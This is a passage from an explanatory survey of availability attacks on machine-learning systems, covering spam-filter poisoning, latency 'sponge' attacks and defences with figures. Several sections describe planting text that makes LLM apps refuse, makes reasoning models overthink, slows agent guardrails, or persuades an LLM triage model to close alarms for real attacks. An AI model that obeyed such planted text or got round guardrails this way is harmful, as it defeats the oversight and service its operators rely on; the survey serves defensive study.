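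Zhang and colleagues answer that causing refusals is stealthier than shutting down the victim's software. They point out that such software often has vulnerabilities. AnythingLLM, a program for building applications on language models, had 46 entries in a public vulnerability database, most involving improper file access. An attacker could use one of these vulnerabilities to add a few words to a template. The program would keep running, and the refusals would come from the provider's server, so the user might well blame an overcautious guardrail.

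This is a good argument that the cause can be hidden, but a user who gets 97 refusals in 100 requests will notice the refusals almost at once. Zhang and colleagues advise users with many failed requests to inspect the whole system by hand, and say inspecting the user's software and its settings can remove the threat. To stay undetected for long, an attacker would probably have to cause fewer refusals, perhaps only on the requests that mattered most.

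The objection has less force when the attacker lacks that kind of access. Zhang and colleagues also describe an attacker who publishes a useful-looking template and waits for people to adopt it, and one who controls a file that an AI agent will read. On Wikipedia, the editors only needed to be able to post on a public talk page. Someone in their position could try to plant instructions that make the agent leak data, but the agent would have to obey them. To cause a refusal, the planted text only has to trigger a safeguard that the developers built to stop the model.

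## Poisoning that blocks harmless inputs or ruins accuracy

Poisoned training data can make a spam filter block legitimate mail, much as it made GPT-3.5 refuse harmless requests in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. A spam filter learns from thousands of messages, and strangers write many of them. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who supplies 1% of a filter's training messages can make it useless. They attacked SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. BogoFilter and one component of SpamAssassin use much the same learning method.

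The attacker in the study writes the body of each message but has little control over the headers. The filter always trains on the attack messages as spam, which is the correct label and the one staff would choose if they labeled the messages by hand.

### How SpamBayes scores a word

SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0, for legitimate, and 1, for spam. Let N_S and N_H be the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) the numbers of each that contain the word w. The raw score is

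P(w) = N_H × N_S(w) / (N_H × N_S(w) + N_S × N_H(w))

If half the training messages are spam, this is simply the share of messages containing the word that are spam. A word that has appeared only once or twice is weak evidence, so the filter mixes the raw score with a starting value x:

f(w) = (s × x + N(w) × P(w)) / (s + N(w))

Here N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word, and s sets how much the starting value counts.

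SpamBayes classifies a new message by choosing up to 150 of its words, those with scores furthest from 0.5, and combining their scores as if each were independent evidence. It labels the message legitimate if the result is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

Suppose the building firm's filter has learned from 500 legitimate messages and 500 spam messages. A rival then sends ten spam messages, each containing thousands of ordinary English words. The table shows what happens to three of those words when the filter retrains, with x = 0.5 and s = 1.

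| Word | Earlier training messages containing it | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| quotation | 20 legitimate, 1 spam | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| lintel | 2 legitimate, 0 spam | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| gazebo | None | 0.50 | 0.95 |

"Quotation" is still a sign of legitimate mail, but a weaker one. "Lintel" has become a sign of spam, because it now appears in ten junk messages and only two real ones. Most words are rare in any one person's mail, so a few attack messages can change the scores of much of the vocabulary. The supplier's next quotation will contain many such words.

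### Dictionary and focused attacks

Adding another word to an attack message doesn't weaken the message's effect on the words already there, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should therefore include as many words as possible. Nelson and colleagues call this a dictionary attack.

They tried two word lists. One was the 98,568-word dictionary of the Aspell spelling checker. The other contained the 90,000 most common words in postings to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, including slang and misspellings that also appear in email. They also simulated an optimal attack that includes every possible word, which nobody could send in practice.

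Barreno and colleagues report the results for training sets of about 1,000 messages, half of them spam, with attack messages making up 1%.

| Attack | Legitimate mail delivered as legitimate | Legitimate mail labeled unsure | Legitimate mail labeled spam | Spam labeled spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0% | 80% |
| Aspell | 66% | 23% | 12% | 98% |
| Usenet | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% |
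| Optimal | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 100% |

The filter caught more spam after every attack. The effect is like lowering the threshold, so anyone who checked only the detection rate would think the filter had improved.

The 1% figure is a share of messages and understates how much text the attacker adds. In the 2008 experiments, 204 Usenet attack messages made up 2% of a training set but contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. Excluding enormous messages from training would probably stop this version of the attack. Nelson and colleagues say attackers could adapt to checks on message size, but didn't test such attacks.

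A focused attack needs far fewer words because it targets one expected message. The rival fills junk mail with the names of the supplier, its products and its employees, and copies phrases from its standard template. Once the filter has trained on this mail, the real quotation resembles the junk. Guessing some of the words can be enough, because the spam scores of the guessed words rise sharply while those of the others fall only slightly. When the attacker guessed half the target's words, the filter labeled the target unsure in 71% of cases and spam in 23%.

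### Reject On Negative Impact

The Berkeley researchers also designed a defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which tests each new message before the filter learns from it. Vassilev and colleagues expand the acronym differently, as "Region of Non-Interest", but they mean the same method. In the version that Barreno and colleagues tested, it works as follows:

1. Start with about 1,000 labeled messages and set 50 aside for calibration.
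2. From the rest, draw three pairs of sets, each with 100 messages for training and 100 for a quiz.
3. For each pair, train one filter on the training set alone and another on the same set plus the new message.
4. Count how many legitimate and how many spam messages each filter gets right in the quiz, and average the changes over the three pairs.
5. Do the same for each calibration message, to learn how much an ordinary message changes the results.
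6. Reject the new message if either count falls unusually far, meaning more than three standard deviations below the median change in calibration.

RONI rejected every dictionary message, and the filter again delivered 95% of legitimate mail. RONI did much worse against focused attacks, as the table shows. The attack messages again made up 1% of the training set, and the percentages are outcomes for the targeted message.

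| Share of the target's words guessed | Delivered, without RONI | Labeled spam, without RONI | Delivered, with RONI | Labeled spam, with RONI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 0% | 79% | 2.7% |
| 30% | 30% | 5.2% | 36% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 23% | 19% | 20% |
| 90% | 0% | 79% | 20% | 62% |
| 100% | 0% | 86% | 21% | 66% |

RONI can detect a dictionary attack message by its effect on the validation set, because the message disrupts the filtering of almost all legitimate mail. A focused attack message is harder to detect because it targets one future email, and the validation set may contain nothing like it. Even when the attacker knew every word of the target email, RONI removed only a quarter of the focused attack messages.

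The defence has drawbacks even when nobody attacks. It rejected about 3% of ordinary messages from training, and the share of legitimate mail delivered fell from 97% to 95%. The share of spam caught rose from 80% to 87%, perhaps because some ordinary messages harm the filter's training more than they help it. Training took about 100 times as long, though the researchers had not optimised the program. RONI might also reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, which would slow the filter's learning. Its test also relies on the initial messages, so an attacker who has already contaminated those could distort the results.

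Nelson and colleagues also tried a defence that needs less computation. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so they reset the filter's thresholds using messages held back from training. The filter then labelled no legitimate mail as spam, but it labelled almost all spam as unsure, even when only 1% of the training messages were poisoned.

### Teaching a worm detector to block normal traffic

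Network defences that write their own blocking rules have a similar weakness. Autograph, which Kim and Karp published in 2004, looks for computers that behave as if infected by a worm, for example by scanning the network for other machines. It then uses the traffic from those computers to derive rules for blocking the worm.

Chung and Mok's "allergy attack", which Barreno and colleagues summarise, exploits both steps. The attacker scans the network from one computer so that Autograph classifies it as infected. The same computer then sends traffic that resembles legitimate requests, such as customers' requests for a shop's order page. Autograph learns a rule from the fake requests and blocks the real customers' requests as well.

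Newsome and colleagues' correlated-outlier attack can cause false positives in the worm detector Polygraph. As in their red herring attack, which causes false negatives, the attacker adds irrelevant features to malicious training samples. The correlated-outlier attack targets Polygraph's statistical learner, which counts each feature as separate evidence of a worm. If the attacker chooses features that are common in normal traffic, a harmless request can contain enough of them for Polygraph to block it.

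According to Nelson and colleagues, Newsome and colleagues proposed the correlated-outlier attack but did not evaluate it on a real system. Some of the attack's assumptions also don't fit SpamBayes. For instance, it assumes the learner uses only features that suggest harm, whereas SpamBayes also counts words that suggest a message is legitimate.

### A limit for every learner

RONI shows that a better training procedure can remove some of the damage. Kearns and Li proved in 1993 that no procedure can remove all of it. They used a standard mathematical model of learning, in which a learner succeeds if it very probably finds a rule with an error rate of at most ε. The attacker has complete control over a fraction β of the training examples. As Barreno and colleagues report the result, the attacker can in general prevent the learner from succeeding if

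β ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

For an error rate of 10%, ε is 0.1 and the limit is 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9%. For an error rate of 1%, the limit is just under 1%.

Suppose a tenth of a firm's mail consists of identical order confirmations. Among 1,000 honest training messages, 100 are confirmations labelled "legitimate". The attacker adds 100 identical copies labelled "spam", which make up about 9% of the resulting 1,100 messages. The learner then has equal evidence for both labels and cannot tell which came from the attacker. If it picks the wrong label, it misclassifies a tenth of the firm's mail. In general, the attacker must add as many mislabelled copies as there are honest examples of that kind of message, so β must be at least (1 − β)ε, which rearranges to the formula above.

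The bound applies to both false positives and false negatives, but keeping contamination below it doesn't make a particular learner safe. With 1% contamination, the bound only rules out a guarantee of less than about 1% error, yet the Usenet attack kept more than half of SpamBayes's legitimate mail from being delivered as legitimate. Most of that damage came from how SpamBayes learns. Barreno and colleagues also caution that not every learning system fits the mathematical model.

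### Raising both kinds of error

The attacks on SpamBayes, Autograph and Polygraph's statistical learner are all meant to block harmless inputs. Other poisoning attacks are designed to cause as many errors as possible, whether false positives or false negatives. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) shows how to do this to a support vector machine with one well-chosen training example.

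The attacker chooses a poisoned example, x_c, and a fixed label for it. Its effect is the loss of the retrained model on a separate set of correctly labeled examples:

L(x_c) = Σ max(0, 1 − y_k f(x_k)), summed over those examples

The true label y_k is +1 or −1, and f(x_k) is the score from a model trained on data that includes the poisoned example. An example adds nothing to the sum if the model classifies it correctly by a comfortable margin, and adds more the further its score is on the wrong side. False positives and false negatives count equally.

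To make the loss large, the attacker copies an ordinary example from one class and gives it the other class's label. The attacker then calculates which small change to the example would raise the loss fastest, makes the change, retrains the model and repeats until the loss no longer rises noticeably.

The researchers tested this on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In the runs they present in detail, one poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, much more than a random wrong label did. The lower part of a poisoned 7 also visibly straightened, making it look more like a 1.

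With so few training images, one example has unusual influence, and the results varied considerably between runs. The attacker also knew all the training data, which Biggio and colleagues call generally unrealistic, though a real attacker could use similar data. Getting a wrong label into the training set may be a bigger obstacle in practice, one the SpamBayes attacker avoids by needing only the correct label "spam".

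Researchers have since designed similar attacks on neural networks, including the error-generic attack by Muñoz-González and colleagues. Vassilev and colleagues note that these optimised attacks may require full access to the model and its training data. Flipping labels at random requires much less knowledge, but an attacker may have to flip a large share of them to do serious damage.

In a small experiment reported in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) changed the labels of 5%, 10% or 20% of 8,000 training images to random wrong ones. They used two image sets, handwritten digits (MNIST) and items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), each with ten classes. They tested three models. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine separate classes with straight boundaries, while the random forest takes a vote among 100 decision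 trees.

| Images and model | Accuracy without poisoning | Points lost at 5% | Points lost at 10% | Points lost at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | 90.05% | 2.40 | 4.15 | 7.05 |
| Digits, linear support vector machine | 84.00% | 2.75 | 3.55 | 4.95 |
| Digits, random forest | 94.75% | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Clothing, logistic regression | 82.95% | 1.90 | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Clothing, linear support vector machine | 76.65% | 5.15 | 6.60 | 6.00 |
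| Clothing, random forest | 84.55% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The random forest lost less than one percentage point of accuracy even with a fifth of its labels wrong, probably because scattered mistakes tend to cancel out when the trees vote. Each result comes from a single random selection and 2,000 test images, so differences of less than a point may be due to chance. An attacker who carefully chose which labels to change might do more harm.

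Vassilev and colleagues say this kind of poisoning lowers accuracy and similar measures so much that operators can usually detect it by monitoring them. Khan and Abusaqer found that backdoor poisoning is much harder to detect this way. On the handwritten digits, their backdoors worked at least 98% of the time and changed ordinary accuracy by at most slightly more than one percentage point.

Kozák and Jureček report that harmless programs altered to look malicious did more damage in the training data of malware detectors than malware altered to look harmless.

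Some newer detectors can be poisoned without any retraining because they use a language model that looks up similar past cases before classifying an input. Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, contaminated between 1% and 30% of such a detector's stored records by relabelling attacks as benign, which mainly causes misses. Their defence gives less weight to records whose content doesn't match their label. It restored all of the detector's original performance at 1% contamination but only 57% at 30%. The original performance was weak, well below that of conventional classifiers on the same data.

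### How many phones an attacker controls

In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. A server sends the current model to a group of devices, called clients. Each client trains it on its own data and returns an update, which is a list of changes to the model's internal numbers. The server averages the updates, applies the result to the model and starts another round.

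An attacker who controls some clients can have them train honestly on bad data, which is called data poisoning, or send any update the attacker chooses, which is called model poisoning. With plain averaging, a single client can then have an enormous effect by sending a large enough update. Norm-bounding, a simple defence, shrinks any update above a set size to that size. If 100 clients take part in a round, one malicious client can then move the average by at most a hundredth of that size.

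Many studies of these attacks assumed that the attacker controls a large share of the clients. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that this is unrealistic for large services. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the clients, as some attacks assume, would control about 250 million phones. The researchers tested much smaller shares, using plain averaging with no defence.

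| Dataset | Accuracy without an attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust. That is fair for data poisoning but generous for model poisoning, which lowered the accuracy of two of the models by nine or ten points when the attacker controlled only one client in 10,000. On Gboard, that share would still be about 100,000 phones. Their evidence of robustness is stronger for systems with defences. With existing robust methods of combining updates, either kind of poisoning by 1% of clients lowered accuracy by less than 1% in most settings. Two of the paper's four authors work at Google Research, and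 Google uses federated learning in Gboard, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

Later papers dispute how reliable such defences are. *XFED* (2026) cites several studies in which carefully designed updates got past "Byzantine-robust" methods, which are meant to work even if some clients behave arbitrarily. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) describes HIDRA, an attack on practical versions of the strongest defences. The error it introduces grows with the square root of the number of values in an update, so it could be ten times as large for a model 100 times the size.

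These attacks undermine the claim that simple defences are enough, but they don't show that anyone can take over a quarter of a service's clients. The expected damage depends on both the defence and the number of clients an attacker can control, and laboratory experiments can measure only the effect of a given number.

### Owners who spoil their own data

Some researchers also use "availability attack" for a technique that protects data from unwanted training. For example, a photographer who wants to show her pictures online without a company training a model on them can make small changes to them before publishing. People don't notice the changes, but a model trained on the pictures performs badly on ordinary photographs. Researchers call such pictures "unlearnable examples".

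An attacker can ruin an image classifier's accuracy by adding patterns to the training pictures that are easier to learn than the pictures' content. Suppose every training picture of a cat contains one faint pattern and every training picture of a dog contains another. A model can label all of these pictures correctly by recognising the patterns, without learning what either animal looks like. It then fails on new photographs, which lack the patterns. The title of *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, a paper cited in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025), refers to this idea.

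The name comes from the shared mathematics, since the photographer and an attacker who wants to ruin a classifier both look for changes to training data that make the finished model as inaccurate as possible. Vassilev and colleagues list attacks that do this by adding noise to training examples without changing their labels. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) cites a 2021 paper whose title shows the protective purpose, *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data*.

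The aims are very different, though. The rival who poisons the building firm's filter corrupts someone else's training data to keep the firm from getting its mail. The photographer alters her own data to stop the person training the model, and she doesn't need to disrupt a service already in use.

The rival succeeds by poisoning 1% of the training messages, while the photographer has to alter nearly all her pictures, because a model can learn normally from any she leaves unchanged. A company that mixes her pictures with millions of ordinary ones may still get a good model. If she later licenses the pictures for training, she will have to supply the originals.

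## Exhausting the model's time and energy

A resource-exhaustion attack, which NIST calls an energy-latency attack, can delay a model's answers without making them wrong. For example, a supplier bidding for a building firm's business might find messages that take the firm's mail filter nearly two minutes to check instead of the usual second, and send enough of them to hold up a rival's quotation past the deadline.

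The attack works on models that do more computation for some inputs than for others of the same size. The attacker's search resembles the search for a disguise in an evasion attack, except that the attacker now looks for the most expensive input. If cost(x) is the time or energy that the model spends on input x, the problem is:

maximise cost(x), subject to x being no larger than an ordinary input

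Without the limit on size, the attacker could simply send an enormous file. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, survey the reasons why inputs of the same size can differ in cost. Five of them matter most here:

- **Output length.** A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes another round of computation.
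- **Early exits.** Some networks stop computing as soon as they are confident of the answer, so a confusing input costs more than a clear one.
- **Post-processing of detected objects.** Software that finds objects in a picture proposes many overlapping boxes and then removes the duplicates, which takes longer if there are more boxes.
- **Hidden reasoning.** A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, which users often can't see, before it answers.
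- **Tool calls.** An agent may search the web or run a program several times during one task, and the model has to process every result.

### Sponge examples

Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Sponge Examples*, called such inputs sponges because they soak up energy. They found two ways to increase the computation a language model does for an input text of fixed length. One is to use strings that the model's vocabulary doesn't cover well, because these split into more tokens. "Athazagoraphobia" makes four tokens, but a single typing mistake turns it into seven. The other is to find a text that leads to a very long output. Some specialised chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so an attacker can also increase energy use on them by looking for inputs that produce fewer zeros.

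The search needs no knowledge of the model. It starts with a pool of random texts, measures how much time or energy the model uses on each one, and keeps the tenth that use the most. It then joins parts of these texts, changes some words at random, and measures again.

The table shows some of the results on a graphics processor, from a version of the search that used information from inside the model. All the texts in a row have the same input size.

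| Task | Ordinary text | Random text | Sponge | Increase in energy | Increase in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 3.4 J | 6.3 J | 7.0 J | 2.1× | 1.3× |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 6.0 J | 81.0 J | 159.9 J | 26.6× | 20.6× |
| English to French | 9.5 J | 25.8 J | 41.0 J | 4.3× | 3.9× |
| English to German | 8.6 J | 13.3 J | 238.7 J | 27.8× | 24.2× |
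| English to Russian | 33.2 J | 91.5 J | 876.9 J | 26.4× | 22.9× |

Random text alone was expensive on some tasks, so an attacker could do some damage without any search.

The researchers also attacked Microsoft's Azure translation service, using only its response times. Ordinary texts took an average of 1 millisecond, while the slowest 50-character sponge took 6 seconds, 6,000 times that average. Some of the translations ran to thousands of characters. Azure gave them confidence scores above 0.9, so a check for low confidence would have missed them. The experiments and testing took about 200,000 queries.

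Image classifiers were much less vulnerable. Gu and colleagues cite a later study in which the original results on images could not be reproduced and energy use rose by at most about 3%. An attacker can do little to increase the time or energy used by a classifier that returns one label after a fixed number of steps.

### Keeping a network from stopping early

An early-exit network has small classifiers attached to some of its intermediate layers. As soon as one is confident enough, the network returns that classifier's answer and skips the remaining layers. In *A Panda?*, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) altered images slightly to keep the early classifiers from being confident enough to exit. By their own measure, this removed 90–100% of the benefit of early exits.

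One test used a network split between a small device and a cloud server, so that easy images never had to leave the device. The attack sent 96% of the images in one collection and 99.97% of those in another to the server. The average response time rose from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds for the first collection and from 7.4 to about 11 milliseconds for the second.

The attack made the system about 22 times slower than normal in one case and 1.5 times slower in the other. According to Gu and colleagues, the paper's headline figure of 1.5 to 5 times compares the delay with the roughly 2 milliseconds the attacker spends altering each image. Accuracy also fell by 75–99% when the attacker had full knowledge of the network, so anyone checking the answers would have noticed that something was wrong.

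### A slow stage in a larger system

An attacker can slow down an object detector, such as one in a self-driving car, while leaving its answers mostly right. *Overload* (2023) explains that a step called non-maximum suppression groups the detector's boxes that cover roughly the same place and keeps one for each object. This takes negligible time on a powerful graphics processor but can matter on a small device. In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) designed a single pattern that an attacker can add to any picture to make the detector propose many objects that don't exist. These extra objects overload the suppression step, while the detector still finds the real ones.

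The effect on the whole system depends on how much of the total time the slow step normally takes. If one step takes a share f of the time and the attack makes it A times slower, the whole system becomes slower by a factor of

1 + f(A − 1)

For example, an attack called SlowTrack made the object-tracking stage of a car's camera system about 454 times slower on average, but the whole system only 28 times slower. These averages fit the formula if tracking normally takes about 6% of the system's running time. If tracking took 0.1%, the same attack would increase the total time by less than half.

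Gu and colleagues also report an independent test of four attacks on non-maximum suppression, which showed them to be much less practical than they had seemed. The attacks didn't carry over to other versions or sizes of the same detector. The testers also calculated that, on a graphics processor, the attacks could not generate enough boxes to exceed a time budget of 100 to 500 milliseconds.

### Planting problems for a reasoning model

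Attackers can waste far more of a reasoning model's time and energy, because the model may write a few lines of reasoning for one question and many pages for another. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and Naseh (2025) attacked applications that read outside material, such as web pages, before answering. The attacker plants a decoy problem in that material. The model works through the decoy as well as the user's question, but its answer is still correct for the context. On three collections of questions, the models produced 13, 46 and 12 times as many reasoning tokens as usual.

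The user may notice only a delay, while whoever pays for the application gets a larger bill. The decoys can also get past safety filters, because each one looks like an ordinary problem and contains nothing harmful.

Gu and colleagues list several later attacks. ReasoningBomb makes reasoning models produce 6 to 7 times as many tokens as ordinary questions do, and ThinkTrap 50 to 100 times as many. ExtendAttack made the responses of OpenAI's o3 more than 2.5 times as long without making them less accurate. Another attack edits the description of a tool that an agent uses, so that the agent calls tools repeatedly. It multiplied the cost of a query by up to 658, and the agent still completed its task. These figures can't be used to rank the attacks, because the models and the definition of an ordinary request differ between studies.

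### Prolonging a guardrail's safety check

*From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of attack to the guardrails that supervise AI agents. Before an agent clicks a button or runs a command, the guardrail examines the proposed action and what the agent has read so far, including text from strangers. It then returns a verdict of "allow" or "block". The agent has to wait for the verdict, so a slow guardrail delays every action.

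A keyword filter used as a guardrail would be quick but easy to fool. Many newer guardrails are language models that write an analysis before giving a verdict. They are typically instructed to go through a list of risks, weigh the evidence for each and then decide.

The attack uses text that resembles this checklist but asks for much more. When this text appears in a web page or file, the guardrail tends to treat it as part of its own procedure and fill in every item. The headings it writes then prompt more text in the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues found that the model gave 9.6 times as much weight to the headings in the prolonged analyses as in normal ones, and that its uncertainty about each next token was half as high. Both findings are consistent with the model filling in a form, but neither proves that this causes the longer analyses.

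The researchers developed the text automatically, keeping the versions that produced the longest reasoning in one open guardrail model, TS-Guard-8B. They then used the resulting texts unchanged on seven other models. The table gives the range for each model across three sets of agent tasks and two search methods.

| Model used as the guardrail | Increase in length of reasoning |
|---|---|
| TS-Guard-8B (used in the search) | 40–50× |
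| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40–63× |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 13–34× |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 17–28× |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19–26× |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17–24× |
| GLM-4.7 | 15–24× |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18–24× |

Zhou and colleagues describe this as 13 to 63 times more tokens, although they counted characters. They compared each result with the result for harmless text of the same length, so longer input to the guardrail doesn't explain the increase.

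Six earlier attacks, including OverThink and ReasoningBomb, lengthened the guardrail's reasoning by a factor of only 1.11 to 1.20, probably because a guardrail inspects a planted puzzle as possible evidence and doesn't try to solve it. The comparison used only Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the researchers had to reconstruct two of the six methods without the original code. The result suggests that attacks on guardrails need a different kind of planted text, not that the earlier attacks are weak against the models they were designed for.

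Delays in complete agent systems varied widely. The largest was in a system where a guardrail checks each message between agents. One check took 730.8 seconds, 148 times as long as normal, but on average, text planted in the messages made checks take 8 times as long. In a test web shop, the average check went from 1.3 to 35.3 seconds. For an agent that writes software, text planted in a project's documentation produced 26 times as much reasoning on average. Such a file stays in the project and can slow every later session that reads it.

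A result for desktop agents is less convincing. The guardrail took 14 times as long, but only after the researchers forced it to keep writing past the point where it would normally stop. The attacker they describe could not control the guardrail in that way.

### What the attack costs the sender

An ordinary denial-of-service attack relies on volume, such as millions of requests that use up a server's connections, so a filter that counts requests can catch it. A resource-exhaustion attack may need only one request of normal size. Gu and colleagues compare it to older attacks on software, in which a short, carefully chosen text makes a search program run extremely slowly. Barreno and colleagues' idea of slowing a mail filter with images works on the same principle.

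A short input can take a lot of computing to process. In the Azure test, 50 characters took up to 6 seconds. But the attacker also has to pay to find such an input, including for the attempts that fail. That expense matters less if the input can be reused. In the guardrail study, each additional variant of the text for software projects cost between 7 and 46 cents to produce, and one planted variant can affect every agent that reads it.

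Pricing also affects who pays for an attack. If a service charges a fixed price per query, the provider pays for the extra computation. If it charges by the token, an attacker who submits an expensive prompt from their own account pays for it. The attacker can avoid this by planting the text in a web page, because whoever runs the agent that reads the page then pays.

### How a few slow requests delay everyone

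The extra computation also delays other users who are waiting for the same machine. Suppose several agents share a guardrail that handles one check at a time. If an ordinary check takes 1 second and a new one arrives every 2 seconds, the guardrail is busy half the time and nobody waits.

Now one of the guardrail's checks takes 100 seconds. The next ordinary check arrives 2 seconds after it starts and waits 98 seconds. Each later check waits 1 second less than the one before it, until the queue clears. In all, 98 ordinary checks wait an average of 49.5 seconds each, so the single slow request causes about 81 minutes of waiting.

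Real requests arrive irregularly, and attackers may send more than one. For random arrivals at a single machine that works through them in order, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula from queueing theory gives the average wait:

W = λ × E[S²] / (2 × (1 − ρ))

Here λ is the average number of arrivals per second, E[S²] is the average of the squared processing times, and ρ is the share of time the machine is busy. Because the times are squared, one 100-second request adds as much to E[S²] as 10,000 one-second requests. In the table, the total stays at one request every 2 seconds on average as 100-second requests replace some of the ordinary ones.

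| Share of requests that are slow | Time the guardrail is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.5 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000 | 55% | 6.1 seconds |
| 1 in 200 | 75% | 50 seconds |
| 1 in 100 | 99.5% | 84 minutes |

When one request in a thousand is slow, the guardrail is hardly busier than before, but the average wait is 12 times as long. This wait is a long-run average, which the queue would take many hours to approach. An operator who monitored only how busy the machine was could easily miss the problem.

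Experiments show the same effect on a smaller scale. When four agents in the guardrail study shared one guardrail and one of them had read the planted text, the others waited 113 to 146 seconds and the system's throughput fell by 23%. Gu and colleagues describe GateDrain, an attack on systems that classify easy images on a small device and send uncertain ones to a shared server. By making the device less certain about images, it roughly doubled the server's work without adding any requests. In a simulation of a server already near capacity, the attack made the 99th-percentile delay for other users' requests more than 10 times as long.

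### Time and token limits

These inputs are difficult to recognise. A widely used detector of planted instructions gave the text from the guardrail study a probability below 0.001 of being an attack. Limiting computation has the advantage that it doesn't require recognising them.

A token limit stops a model after it has written a set number of tokens. An attacker can still use everything up to the limit, so the protection depends on how close the limit is to normal use. Gu and colleagues cite a survey of 1,455 public translation models, of which 1,370 had limits of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs. If a normal output is 25 tokens long, a limit of 500 still lets an attacker make it 20 times as long. A lower limit would cut off some long but legitimate outputs. Setting the limit is harder for a reasoning model, because nobody knows in advance how much reasoning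 the next question will need. Telling the model to be brief doesn't solve this, since it may not follow the instruction.

A time limit restricts how long any one request can occupy the machine. In the queueing example, cutting off every check after 10 seconds reduces the average wait from 84 minutes to 1.1 seconds when one request in 100 is slow. But if the attacker makes one request in 10 slow, the average wait rises to 55 seconds. In the test web shop, each step still took an average of 22 seconds with a 30-second limit, 17 times as long as normal. The system must also either allow a request whose check times out (fail open) or block it (fail closed), and either choice may benefit the attacker.

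Limits also have to take effect before the slow computation. One popular object detector keeps at most 300 objects per picture by default, but it applies this limit after non-maximum suppression, when that computation is already done. Limiting the time for each step doesn't limit the total time. An agent that takes 30 actions and waits 29 seconds for each check never exceeds a 30-second limit per check, but it waits over 14 minutes in total.

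An operator could instead limit how much computation each user can use. This works against someone who sends demanding requests from one account, but not against someone with thousands of accounts. It can also harm legitimate users when the attacker has planted text in a web page, because the requests then come from those users and use up their allowances.

A budget shared by all unknown users stops attackers from using multiple accounts to get around per-account limits. In a simulated flood of requests from fake identities, a defence against GateDrain used such a budget to cut the delay for the slowest legitimate requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But it also turned away 52% of the legitimate requests from users who had not logged in, compared with 3% without the shared budget. The small device answered those requests itself, less accurately than the server would have.

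## How one failure turns into the other, and what defences trade

A limit on computing time protects a service but turns some legitimate users away. Many defences similarly reduce one kind of failure by accepting more of another. Attackers can also use one failure to cause another. A flood of false positives can lead to harmful messages reaching the inbox, and a slow check can lead to a false positive or a false negative.

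### More alarms than anyone can read

Suppose the filter that receives a million messages a day, 100 of them harmful, delivers every message but raises an alarm for each one it flags. Staff review the alarms and remove the harmful messages. They can review 1,200 alarms a day and normally receive 1,095, of which 95 are for harmful messages, so they review every alarm.

An attacker then raises the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1%. The filter still detects 95 harmful messages, but it now raises 10,094 alarms, and the staff can read only about 12% of them. If they read in random order, they find about 11 of the 95. The other 84 stay in people's inboxes, just as if the filter had missed them. Anyone who tested the filter alone would still measure a detection rate of 95%.

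One day of this leaves 8,894 alarms unread. On a normal day, the staff can read only 105 more alarms than the filter raises, so they would need about 85 days to clear the backlog.

Reading the highest-scoring alarms first lets the staff find all 95 real threats if those threats score higher than the false alarms. If the false alarms score higher, the staff spend the whole day on them and find no real threats, so an attacker who sends decoys has reason to make them look as serious as possible.

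The firm could instead hold every flagged message until someone reviews it. That would keep the 84 harmful messages out of the inbox, but it would also delay about 8,800 harmless ones.

Growth can cause the same problem without an attacker. In Canale's simulation of a large technology company, one detection system found 62% of attacks if analysts could handle ten false positives a day. When users and traffic grew tenfold, it found 32%. The computing cost per event hardly changed, so faster machines would not have helped.

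### Letting a language model close alarms

One response to overload is to have a language model close the alarms that look harmless. In the simulation, this removed about 90% of the false positives. But the model also closed every alarm for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks the system had detected, so no analyst would have heard of those attacks.

Attackers could make this worse by writing cover stories into text they controlled, such as a command line. One successful story was that a debugging tool was authorised for an urgent repair. The weaker of two models closed 19 of 46 attacks without any cover story. An automated attacker got it to close 56% of the remaining 27, with up to eight attempts at each.

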